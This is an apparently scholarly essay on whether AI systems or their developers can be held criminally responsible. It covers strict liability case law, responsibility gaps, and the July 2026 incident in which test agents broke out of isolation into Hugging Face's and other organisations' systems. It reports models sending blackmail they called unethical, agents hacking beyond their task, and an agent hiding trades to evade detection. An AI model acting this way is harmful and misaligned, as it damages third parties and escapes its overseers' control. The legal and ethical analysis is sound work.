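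The comparison with children shows that the law already separates intention from culpability. But the common law excused the ten-year-old who pushed his sister into the canal only if he did not know that it was wrong, and that condition does not fit language models very well. Before sending the threat, several models in the blackmail test wrote that it was unethical. A sane adult who did that would have no excuse under the M'Naghten test, which requires only a fairly shallow knowledge of right and wrong.

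Lagioia and Sartor compare such a system to a psychopath who knows the facts and the rules but has no moral motive to comply. Courts generally hold psychopaths responsible, and Lagioia and Sartor conclude that an AI system would not need moral motivation to be criminally responsible either. They add that the main argument for excusing psychopaths is that punishing people who cannot understand that their acts are wrong violates their fundamental rights, and that this argument does not apply to a machine without such rights.

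This removes an objection to punishing machines, but it isn't a reason to punish them. Lagioia and Sartor seem to recognize this, since they think the decision should depend on practical matters such as deterrence. The Max Planck project's conclusion may also be right for a different reason from the one that excuses young children. The modern rule of infancy protects even a fifteen-year-old who knows what murder is, because an ordinary criminal court is the wrong place to deal with him. It could also be the wrong place to deal with machines, if punishing them achieved nothing.

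### What would punishing a machine achieve?

**Retribution** aims to give offenders what they deserve. Abbott and Sarch think that punishing a machine would not be unfair to it, because it feels nothing and has no well-being to damage. For the same reason, it is hard to see how a machine could get what it deserved. They consider the reply that a machine could have interests without feelings, much as drought is bad for a tree, but many philosophers doubt that a tree has interests in the relevant sense. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues instead that revenge on a robot might give its victims some satisfaction. Abbott and Sarch reply that the popularity of a punishment does not make it just. They also worry that a criminal conviction would suggest that machines are on a par with people.

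Deterrence works on people partly because they learn that others were punished and do not want to be punished themselves. Current AI systems do not respond to criminal convictions in this way. Abbott and Sarch point out that destroying a system could still deter its owner, who would lose money. But a court could get the same effect by fining the owner, without putting a machine on trial.

Nerantzi and Sartor argue in *‘Hard AI Crime’* (2024) that an AI agent could be deterred even if nobody could meaningfully blame it, because it could weigh sanctions against gains. Suppose a trading agent could make $1 million by manipulating a market, with a 10% chance that regulators catch it. If its developers make it count a $12 million penalty for getting caught, the expected penalty is $1.2 million. This is more than the agent would gain, so it would be deterred before acting, without a trial.

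Making an agent think like this is risky. If it hid its trades well enough to cut the chance of detection to 1%, the expected penalty would fall to $120,000 and the crime would be profitable again. Lagioia and Sartor warn that an agent able to weigh rules against its goals may break the rules whenever doing so serves those goals. A flat prohibition would avoid this, but they note that rigid rules also cause problems. A self-driving car that could never cross a solid line might hit pedestrians instead of swerving around them. Abbott and Sarch add that it is much easier to program a car never to run a red light than to program it to run one only in an emergency.

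**Prevention** is the most promising of the three aims. People can switch a dangerous system off, retrain it or limit its access to other systems without a guilty verdict, just as New York's health authorities confined Mary Mallon without one. They would have to deal with every copy, since deleting one leaves others that could still do the same thing.

Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is conceivable but not justified. They argue that lawmakers would have to give machines some form of legal personhood, which might lead to demands for rights as well. Modest changes to the criminal law for people, together with wider civil liability, could achieve most of what punishing AI would. The Max Planck project would likewise punish only people, such as those who release an agent without a mechanism to make it obey the law.

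A machine's intent is still relevant. Lagioia and Sartor argue that intentional harm is a different kind of malfunction from accidental harm and needs a different repair. The medical robot that lacked information about its patient's allergy needs better information or a narrower job. The robot that killed its patient to save money needs a different goal, because better information about allergies would help it kill more patients.

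## Why does the law sometimes convict without a guilty mind?

Some offences require no guilty mind for at least part of what they forbid. Legislatures created them mainly to put pressure on people who can prevent harm. That reason applies much better to the companies that build and use AI agents than to the agents themselves, even though a prosecutor who could never prove what an agent intended might hope to convict it of such an offence.

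### Usually only one element is strict

In a strict liability offence, the prosecution does not have to prove *mens rea* for at least one element of the *actus reus*, though it usually still has to prove it for the rest. Civil law also has strict liability, which makes people pay compensation.

In the Privy Council case *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v Attorney General of Hong Kong* (1984), builders had removed part of a temporary support system that the approved plans required for safety. The law forbade them to deviate from the plans "in any material way", meaning in a way that mattered. The judges held that the prosecution had to prove that the company knew it was deviating from the plans, but not that it knew the deviation was material, so liability was strict only on the question of materiality.

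The UK Supreme Court case *Pwr v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022) concerned three people who had carried Kurdish flags at a demonstration about Turkey's actions in Syria. It is an offence in Britain to display something in public in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion that the person displaying it supports a banned organisation. The prosecution had to prove that the demonstrators knew they were displaying the flags, but not that they meant to arouse suspicion or knew that they would.

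American courts take a similar approach. A footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994) discusses a law against shipping acid without the right documents. To break that law, a haulier must at least know that he is carrying something dangerous, so one who honestly thought his tank held distilled water would probably not be guilty.

### From taverns to narcotics

In 1849 a Connecticut court held that a tavernkeeper could be guilty of selling drink to a habitual drunkard even if he did not know the man was one. In the 1860s, Massachusetts courts took the same view of people who unknowingly sold adulterated milk. Justice Robert Jackson traced this history for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Morissette v. United States* (1952) and attributed much of it to the Industrial Revolution. Powerful machines injured workers, fast traffic injured pedestrians, and a bad batch of food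 could now make people ill in many towns. Lawmakers responded with detailed safety rules and often enforced them with small criminal penalties. Lawyers call violations of these rules public welfare offences.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to narcotics in *United States v. Balint* (1922). Prosecutors had charged Balint and others with selling derivatives of opium and coca leaves without the official order form. The defendants objected that prosecutors had not alleged they knew what the drugs were. Chief Justice Taft answered that Congress had weighed the possible injustice to an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers and decided to protect the buyers. He added that sellers can find out what they are selling, and that it is hard to prove what they knew.

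### Scrap metal, cannabis and a rifle

If those reasons applied to every crime, hardly anyone could plead an honest mistake. Courts have therefore had to decide where to stop.

In December 1948 a scrap collector named Morissette went deer hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan. He didn't get a deer, so he took three tons of rusty practice-bomb casings to cover the cost of the trip, and later sold them for $84. He said he had thought they were abandoned, but the trial judge told the jury that this was no defence. His sentence was light, two months in prison or a $200 fine, but a conviction would still have marked him as a thief. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because stealing is an ancient crime that has always required a guilty intention.

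Stephanie Sweet, a teacher, rented a farmhouse in Oxfordshire and let out its rooms. While she was away, police found that people had been smoking cannabis there. The magistrates accepted that she had known nothing about it, but convicted her of being "concerned in the management" of premises used for smoking cannabis and fined her £25. The House of Lords quashed the conviction in *Sweet v Parsley* (1969). Lord Reid said that when a statute does not mention *mens rea* (a guilty mind), courts should presume that Parliament did not mean to make criminals of blameless people. Courts could relax this presumption for "quasi-criminal" acts, which carry little disgrace, but a drug conviction carries a real stigma. He added that hundreds of thousands of people took in lodgers, and that no amount of vigilance could stop a lodger from smoking in his own room.

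The defendant in *Staples* owned a rifle that somebody had altered so that it could fire automatically, which legally made it a machine gun. He had not registered it as one, and the offence carried up to ten years in prison. He testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew it could. In an earlier case about unregistered hand grenades, the Court had required proof that the defendant knew they were grenades, but not that he knew they were unregistered. The Court reasoned that anyone who has grenades should expect them to be regulated, whereas Americans have long owned ordinary rifles lawfully. Two dissenting judges thought that the owner of a rifle so easily converted into a machine gun should expect regulation too.

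### The company president and the rats

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this kind of liability to a man who may never have gone near the danger. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration told him by letter that rodents were getting into the company's Philadelphia warehouse. The next year, inspectors found rat and mouse droppings and a gnawed bale of lime jelly in its Baltimore warehouse. Park learned of this by letter, and his vice president for legal affairs told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but there were still rodents.

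Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the court fined him $50 on each. An appeals court thought the prosecution should have had to prove some "wrongful action" by Park, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Under what lawyers now call the responsible corporate officer doctrine, the prosecution must prove that the defendant had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, but not that he took part in it or knew of it.

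Under this doctrine, an officer can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. If he produces evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not. Park would have found this argument difficult to make, because his system had already failed in Philadelphia, largely under the same people, and he admitted that he was responsible for the system. His conviction therefore looks rather like one for negligence, except that the prosecution did not have to prove that a reasonable president would have done more.

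Lord Diplock set a similar limit in Miss Sweet's case. He thought that courts could infer a stricter duty when people choose to take part in a regulated and potentially dangerous activity, but only if the accused can do something to prevent the offence, such as supervising staff, inspecting goods or improving business methods. He cited the case of Lim Chin Aik, whom a court in Singapore had convicted of breaking an order banning him from the country, although nobody had published the order or told him about it. The Privy Council quashed the conviction. Punishing people like him could not make anyone more careful, since they would have no reason to suspect that such an order existed.

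By the time of the Hong Kong builders' case, this limit had become part of a general test, which the later English case *R v Muhamad* quotes. Courts presume that an offence requires *mens rea*, especially if it is "truly criminal". They set that presumption aside only if the statute clearly implies strict liability and deals with a matter of social concern, such as public safety, and if strict liability would encourage people to be more vigilant.

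| Factor | Favours strict liability | Favours requiring *mens rea* |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the public | Narcotics, bad food, unsafe building sites | Rusty bomb casings |
| Kind of activity | A regulated trade that people choose to enter | Everyday life, such as taking in a lodger |
| Penalty and stigma | A small fine and little disgrace | A long prison sentence, or the name of thief |
| Power to prevent the harm | A president who can change how his warehouses are run | A landlady who cannot watch every room |

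Courts weigh these factors together and have not been very consistent about the penalty. The Hong Kong builders faced up to three years in prison, and the flag-carriers faced a conviction under terrorism law. In *United States v. Marschall* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals upheld Richard Marschall's conviction for shipping misbranded drugs, although the prosecution had not proved that he knew they were misbranded. For a repeat offender, that crime is a felony with a maximum sentence of three years. Defending strict liability on the ground that it leads only to small fines therefore justifies only part of the actual law.

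### What does strict liability achieve?

An invented example shows what a legislature gains and loses by convicting without a guilty mind. Suppose that 100 dairies sold watered milk last year. Ninety were careless. The other ten took every reasonable precaution, but a supplier deceived them. The prosecutor can prove carelessness against only 30 of the careless dairies, because the other 60 kept no records and their staff will not talk.

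| Rule | Careless dairies convicted | Careful dairies convicted |
|---|---|---|
| The prosecutor must prove carelessness | 30 | 0 |
| A dairy escapes if it proves that it took care | 85 | 2 |
| Care is irrelevant | 90 | 10 |

Strict liability convicts 60 more careless dairies than the ordinary rule does, but it also convicts ten careful ones. A third rule would acquit any dairy that proved it took care. If five careless dairies wrongly persuaded the court and two careful ones could not prove their case, this rule would still convict nearly as many careless dairies as strict liability, and it would spare eight of the ten careful ones. Lord Reid was surprised that Parliament had not used this method more often. He also mentioned two other options, which were to require gross negligence or to excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, as Australian courts did.

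Difficulty of proof is therefore a better reason to shift the burden of proof than to ignore whether the defendant took care. The difficulty is also easy to exaggerate. In the rifle case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that prosecutors can often prove knowledge from circumstances, since anyone who fires an automatic weapon soon learns that it is automatic.

Supporters of strict liability can reply that the quality of future milk matters more than past convictions. A dairy has less reason to be careful if it expects to escape conviction by making excuses. Hart, who disliked strict liability, made a similar point against Jeremy Bentham. Bentham had argued that punishing people who have a good excuse is useless, because the threat could not have stopped them. Hart answered that punishing them might still deter other people, who would otherwise hope to get away with a false excuse.

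Strict liability can also encourage precautions that no court would yet require as reasonable care. A dairy that can escape liability by taking ordinary care has little reason to pay for a new test that none of its competitors uses. If it is liable for every pint of watered milk, it may buy the test or invent a better one. This advantage is greatest in a new industry, where nobody is sure what reasonable care would be. But it depends on the size of the penalty. A large company may treat a $50 fine as a cost of doing business, while a heavy penalty could drive careful people out of a useful trade. Whether strict liability makes people more careful is a question of fact, but the judges in these cases mostly assumed the answer.

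### Wootton's proposal

Barbara Wootton, a British social scientist and magistrate, wanted to go much further. In *Crime and the Criminal Law* (1963), she argued that the main purpose of the criminal courts should be to prevent harmful acts, not to punish wickedness. A death is just as bad for the victim whether it results from malice, negligence or accident. She therefore thought that courts considered *mens rea* at the wrong stage. They should first decide only whether the accused did the forbidden act, and consider the accused's state of mind afterwards, when deciding what would prevent a repeat.

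Under this system, a court would convict all five of the nurses who gave their patients a fatal dose of morphine, including the one who believed a false label. The nurse who killed for an inheritance might then spend many years in custody, while the one misled by the label might go straight back to work. Wootton welcomed the spread of strict liability offences because she thought they were already moving the law in this direction.

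Hart objected that Wootton's system would give officials far more power over ordinary people. Under the present law, people who avoid deliberate and careless wrongdoing can be fairly confident that the criminal courts will leave them alone. Under Wootton's system, a court could impose whatever treatment it thought useful on anyone who tripped and knocked a stranger down the stairs. Hart also argued that people care a great deal about whether a blow was deliberate, and that a law which ignored the difference until sentencing would not reflect how they see each other. Some acts are also crimes only because of *mens rea*. A court that ignored the failed poisoner's intention, for example, would find that he had done nothing forbidden.

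These are strong objections to treating people this way, but most of them do not apply to a machine that has no life to plan or liberty to lose. If an AI agent gives a fatal dose, it makes sense to establish what it did, and only then to ask why and how to prevent it from happening again. But accident investigators already do this without needing a conviction. The NTSB, for example, worked out what Uber's software had done in Tempe and why.

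### Condemning people who did nothing wrong

The main objection to strict liability is that it can convict someone who is not at fault. Hart's principle of fair opportunity explains why this seems wrong. For example, a careful dairy that sold watered milk had no real chance to obey the law.

The legal philosopher Andrew Simester argues that a conviction can itself be a wrong, however small the fine. By convicting someone of a serious crime, the state tells the public that she is culpable, which is false if she was not at fault. Even if a court had let Stephanie Sweet off without a fine, her neighbours and employers would still have heard that she had committed a drug offence. Simester's objection is much weaker for minor regulatory offences, because few people think worse of a shopkeeper whose scales were slightly inaccurate.

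Douglas Husak has a different worry, because most of these offences are only partly strict. Many of the people convicted have done something wrong, but they may receive the same punishment as people who did much worse. For example, a man who sells what he thinks is a mild unlicensed painkiller deserves some punishment, but less than a man who knows he is selling opium. If the law ignores what each man knew, it may punish the first more than he deserves.

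Antony Duff distinguishes between having to answer for something and being liable for it. If a dairy's milk makes people ill, it may be fair to make the owner explain in court what precautions she took, but it is harder to justify convicting her whatever she says. This distinction gives a principled reason to prefer the rule that lets a dairy defend itself by proving it took care.

Defenders of strict liability often reply that nobody has to sell milk or run a grocery chain, and that people who make money from a dangerous trade can fairly bear its risks. This is a good reason to expect more care from them, but a weaker reason to convict those who took that care, since they did nothing wrong by choosing to sell milk. Other defenders rely on officials to be sensible. In Miss Sweet's case, the prosecution suggested that a court could give a truly innocent person an absolute discharge, which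 is a conviction without a penalty. That does not answer Simester, who objects to the conviction itself.

Legislatures could avoid his objection by removing the stigma, for instance by replacing convictions with administrative fines. They would lose some deterrence, because a company president partly fears the disgrace. So strict liability seems easiest to justify when the penalty is modest, the conviction carries little stigma, and the accused can escape liability by proving that she took proper care.

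### Could strict liability reach the machine?

Strict liability only spares the prosecution from proving fault. The law still assumes that the accused is the kind of agent who could have obeyed. So the fact that courts can convict people without a guilty mind doesn't show that they could convict an AI system that lacks one.

Even where the law ignores what the accused knew, it usually considers what she was able to do. Lord Diplock noted that English judges have always read statutory offences as applying only to people who are sane under the M'Naghten test, though no statute says so. He added that sleepwalking, duress and unavoidable accidents would also be excuses. The prosecution in the same case accepted that a driver attacked by bees has a defence to dangerous driving, because he is not really driving. An officer like Park can plead that he was powerless. In 1997, however, an English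 court held that insanity was no defence to drink-driving, though a later court criticized its reasoning.

This supports holding developers and operators strictly liable in some cases. Suppose a hospital puts an AI agent in charge of its morphine pumps. The activity is dangerous, and the hospital and the developer both chose to take part in it. Patients cannot check the agent's work, but the developer can test it on thousands of simulated patients, and the hospital can fit the pumps with a limit that the agent cannot override. Outsiders would find it hard to prove carelessness because the two organisations hold the test results and the logs. Nobody is yet sure what reasonable care with such an agent involves, so encouraging precautions beyond current practice also has some value. An executive who had received two warnings about wrong doses and left the matter to subordinates would be in much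 the same position as Park.

The same factors give less support for convicting ordinary users. A man who asks a chatbot to tidy his accounts, and does not notice that it has invented an expense, is more like Miss Sweet than a drug wholesaler. He is doing something ordinary and has little control over how the program works. A developer may also be powerless in some cases, for example if someone steals a model and removes its safeguards.

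None of this is a reason to convict the agent, since current AI systems, unlike company presidents, do not respond to convictions.

Even if people can alter a machine so that it does respond, its owner or manufacturer is the one who responds to the penalty, by fixing the machine. They can retrain it after a fatal dose, and it may then check every prescription twice, but they can also repair a leaking milk pump, and nobody would convict the pump to get it repaired.

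The reply is stronger if the agent itself takes penalties into account, like the trading agent that Nerantzi and Sartor imagine. Suppose the morphine agent learns that hospitals shut down agents that give fatal doses, and starts to check its doses more carefully. It could then do something to avoid the offence, which would meet Lord Diplock's condition in a functional sense. The case for strict liability would begin to apply to the agent directly, whether or not it felt or understood anything in a deeper sense.

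Even then, the penalty would affect the agent only because its developer had built or trained it to take penalties into account. A developer with no reason to do this might not bother, so the law would still need to put pressure on the developer. The penalty would also have to achieve something that a simple instruction could not. The hospital could test this by running the agent on the same 1,000 imaginary patients under two sets of instructions, one with a notice about shutdowns and the other with an order to check every dose twice. If the order worked just as well, the hospital could make the agent more careful without a court case.

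## If an AI system cannot be blamed, is anyone left to blame?

A court can make a hospital pay for a fatal dose that its AI agent gave, but the payment does not show that anyone deserves blame for the death. If the agent cannot deserve blame, the obvious candidates are the people who built it and those who deployed it. They may also have an excuse if they could neither foresee nor prevent what the agent did. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a system causes harm and no person or organisation meets the conditions for blame.

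### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). When an ordinary machine such as a lathe injures somebody, usually either the manufacturer made it badly or the operator used it badly. Matthias was interested in machines that go on learning after they leave the factory, so that their behaviour depends partly on events that no manufacturer chose. His argument runs roughly as follows:

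1. A person deserves blame for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen what it might do.
2. Nobody can predict or control the behaviour of a machine that goes on learning in use.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
4. Therefore, when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody who deserves blame for it.

Matthias thought that society would have to choose between giving up such machines and living with the gap.

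Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and blaming them for its decisions would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander sent the aircraft into battle but did not choose its target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer.

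Sparrow concluded from this that armies should not use such weapons, because in a just war somebody must be able to answer for the killing. He did not mean to excuse anybody. A company that releases an unpredictable agent and later argues that nobody could have known what it would do is using Sparrow's premises while ignoring his conclusion.

John Danaher described a related problem in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016). After a serious wrong, people often want the culprit to suffer as well as compensate the victim. Danaher expected robots to cause more and more harm, and people to keep looking for someone to punish. But the robot would not be a fitting target, and often neither would its makers. He warned that the public might pick a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that punished nobody. He also noted that opponents of retribution might see the gap as an opportunity.

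Strict liability does not close Danaher's gap. If a delivery robot runs over and kills a man, his widow may receive a million dollars from the manufacturer and still feel that nobody has answered for his death. It is less certain how many people would feel this way. If people judge machines much as they judge faulty products, as Hidalgo's results suggest, few will want revenge.

### Blame for releasing the machine

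The weakest part of Matthias's argument is the second premise. A man who releases a tiger in a public park cannot predict whom it will bite, but he can predict that it may bite someone, and that is enough to blame him. Similarly, people who release a system they know is unpredictable may be to blame for that choice, even if the particular harm surprises them.

Johannes Himmelreich makes a reply of this kind to Sparrow in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), arguing that commanders have some control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. The commander in Sparrow's example could decide whether and where to launch the aircraft, even though she could not choose its targets. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. For example, even if it would be unfair to punish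 a developer, we could still demand that she explain her decisions, or criticize the priorities they reveal.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would matter. That is hard to do because if the people who released a system took an unjustifiable risk, they are to blame for taking it, and if the risk was reasonable and they took proper care, the harm was an accident. A well-tested vaccine very occasionally kills a patient, and nobody thinks this leaves blame with no one to bear it.

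This seems to close most responsibility gaps, but it leaves a difference in the amount of blame. A human pilot who deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers would be a murderer, while a commander who sent out an unreliable autonomous aircraft that did the same would be reckless at worst. If machines take over more decisions of this kind, some killings that would once have been murder will be the fault only of a careless official. Danaher's gap would then be narrower than he feared, but people who wanted a murderer punished would still be disappointed.

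Blame can also be hard to assign in a large organisation. Suppose that ten teams work on an agent, and each accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance that its own part will cause a disaster. The chance that at least one part will cause one is about 1 in 100. If the company should not have accepted more than 1 in 500, it has taken an unreasonable risk, even though each team's decision may have been reasonable on its own. Whoever had the job of adding up the risks is the natural person to blame, and if nobody had that job, the fault lies with whoever organised the work that way.

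### A gap in control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that harm done by an autonomous machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think the debate should focus instead on what they call a control gap, where a machine may not control its own behaviour well enough to keep the risk to an acceptable level.

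The standard they have in mind is Fischer and Ravizza's responsiveness to reasons. A machine may not be able to meet it fully, but its designers can try to make it behave as if it did. A self-driving car should slow down for a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, as a driver who saw a reason to spare her would. Uber's car in Tempe did not, so it had a control gap.

A control gap exists before anyone is hurt, and blaming someone does not close it. If Uber had dismissed the engineer who designed the one-second delay, the car would have been just as likely to hit the next pedestrian. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are therefore right that control is more urgent than blame. But people who expect to be blamed for a control gap have a reason to close it. Whether they deserve the blame depends on what they knew about the gap and what they could have done about it.

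### The break-ins of July 2026

These questions became practical in July 2026. According to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert to its clients (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models with some of their safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own agents had carried it out, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

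The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three other organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a mistake in how it had set up the tests.

Matthias's second premise fits these cases badly. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI predicted that the agents would attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI was testing how well they could break into computers, so a break-in was the most obvious risk. Cohen and colleagues report that some observers called the incident "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", since people had decided to reduce the safeguards. Others stressed how little human direction the agents had needed, and both descriptions could be accurate.

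OpenAI has a respectable defence to the charge of hubris. Developers need to find out how dangerous a model is before they release it, and a test with every safeguard in place might not show this. Virologists have a similar reason to grow lethal viruses, but they have to do it in sealed laboratories. The better the reason for such an experiment, the more its safety depends on isolation. How much blame anyone at OpenAI deserves therefore depends mainly on how good the isolation was, given what they knew about the agents, and on who decided that it was good enough.

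Anthropic's position is slightly different, because it had told its models that they had no internet access. If it believed this, it did not knowingly take the risk, and its blame depends on whether a careful company would have checked. It might resemble the nurse who misplaced the decimal point, or the one who relied on a false label.

### Access, permission and knowledge

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Nearly any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. The prosecution has to prove access, lack of authorisation and a guilty state of mind.

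The first two are fairly easy to establish in the Hugging Face case. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems, and the company had not given them or OpenAI permission. The third is much harder to establish. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the Justice Department's guidance that prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson adds that nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told the agents to hack anyone, or even suggested it.

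| What the prosecution must prove | The agents | People at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a protected computer | Yes | Only through the agents |
| No authorisation | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to gain access, and knowledge of the facts that made it unauthorised | Perhaps, in a functional sense | Apparently not |

The agents come closest to meeting all three requirements, but no court can convict them, and the people a court could convict seem to lack the guilty mind.

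Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident would make it read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm's substitution is a good way to see how serious the conduct was. But it also introduces an employee, a person whom a court can convict and whose state of mind it can often attribute to her employer. The prosecution has no such person, because an AI agent is neither a person nor an employee. Ohm evidently knew this, because he also told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

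Cohen and colleagues think that prosecutors might do better with a different offence in the same Act, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They suggest that it could be reckless to run a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. That is plausible, but recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A burglar who knocks over a candle and burns the house down would fit this pattern, but a man who recklessly leaves his gate open and lets his badly trained dog get into a neighbour's kitchen would not.

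The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues mention are limited because both involve defendants who deliberately sent software to other people's computers. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself onto university, government and military computers and made many of them crash. He had not meant to damage them, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991) because he had meant the program to get into them. In 2021 a court in Georgia let a car owner proceed with a claim against Porsche, which had sent a faulty software update to its customers' cars.

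Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit of the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at" a charge under the Act as it stands. He seems to be right about the July break-in. An order President Trump signed in June doesn't change this. It tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for the purpose of breaking into computers, and a president cannot remove an element of an offence by making its enforcement a priority.

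As of early August, no court had decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system. Two months later, lawyers were still arguing about whether anyone could bring a charge.

### Whose knowledge is it?

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in and found that agents joined in while recognising that it was outside their task. If employees had recognised this, a prosecutor would have excellent evidence of a guilty mind, but with agents it is unclear whose knowledge this is.

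It might belong only to the agents. They would then resemble the models in the blackmail test that wrote that a threat was unethical and sent it anyway. This does not help a prosecutor, but it matters to anyone trying to make agents safer, because it suggests that explaining their task more clearly might not be enough.

A court might instead treat the information in an AI agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge, just as it can combine what several clerks know and attribute it to their bank. This would extend the doctrine from people to software. But a company would "know" much less if it kept no record of its agents' reasoning, so lawyers might advise developers to stop keeping the records that investigators most need.

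The third possibility is that members of staff had the knowledge, but only if they read what the agents wrote, or learned of it in some other way, while there was still time to act. A company can hold information that none of its staff know. Knight Capital's staff had the emails about Power Peg in their inboxes, and nobody acted on them. If the staff should have looked, they may have been negligent. They would be more to blame if they were wilfully blind, like a nurse who suspects poison and chooses not to read the label.

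Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specializes in cybersecurity and AI, told Johnson that the first company to suffer such an incident can say it did not know its agents could behave this way. He argued that nobody can say this after the second, third or fourth incident.

Kajunju is right that a company cannot go on being surprised. But knowing that agents *can* break out is different from knowing that they *will* do so in a particular test. Suppose that each test carries a 1% chance of a break-in, and that a company runs 500 tests a year. The chance of at least one break-in during the year is

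1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The company can be practically certain that some test will go wrong this year. But before any given test, it can truthfully say that a break-in is very unlikely. Criminal liability usually depends on the particular act. A car manufacturer knows that some of its customers will die in its cars, but we do not say that it knowingly kills them.

Repeated incidents are therefore better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge. Recklessness would be enough for many purposes, including moral blame, but the federal hacking offences require intentional access. Kajunju accepts that applying the Act to these cases could be complicated. His argument also depends on when OpenAI learned of the earlier incidents. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in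 May. But the attack did not come to light until after July, so it is evidence of what OpenAI knew in July only if someone there had already heard about it.

### The suit in California

On September 29, 2026, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. As Constantin notes, CNBC reported that this appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST says it has a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the break-in. It is seeking a court order to prevent future break-ins, not damages.

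OpenAI replied that the break-in was a serious incident and said it had taken several actions in response, but called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which LASST is trying to enforce through the state's unfair competition law. In one respect, the California law is easier to apply to a developer than the federal one, because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer *or causes it to be accessed*. A company whose agents break into a computer has arguably caused the access, even if it did not access the computer itself. Because this is a civil case, LASST does not have to prove its claims beyond a reasonable doubt.

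LASST still has to prove knowledge, and its complaint makes separate claims about what the agents knew and what people at OpenAI knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Proving this last claim would make a much stronger case than proving only that OpenAI switched the safeguards off, because a company can know that its agents lack safeguards without knowing that they are breaking into anything.

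The same difficulty could return even if LASST wins. Part of the order it seeks would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation or causing others to do so. If more agents broke out and nobody at OpenAI noticed, the company could say it had obeyed. Another part would forbid unfair business practices, which might cover careless testing even if nobody knew of a break-in.

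### A law against blaming the machine

LASST expects OpenAI to say that the agents acted on their own, but a California law in force since January 1, 2026 rules out that defence. Section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, passed as Assembly Bill 316, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that these defendants cannot argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

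The section removes an excuse without creating a new kind of liability. The plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim, and the defendant can still present evidence that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. So OpenAI may still argue that it did not know, but it may not argue that the agents, rather than the company, are responsible.

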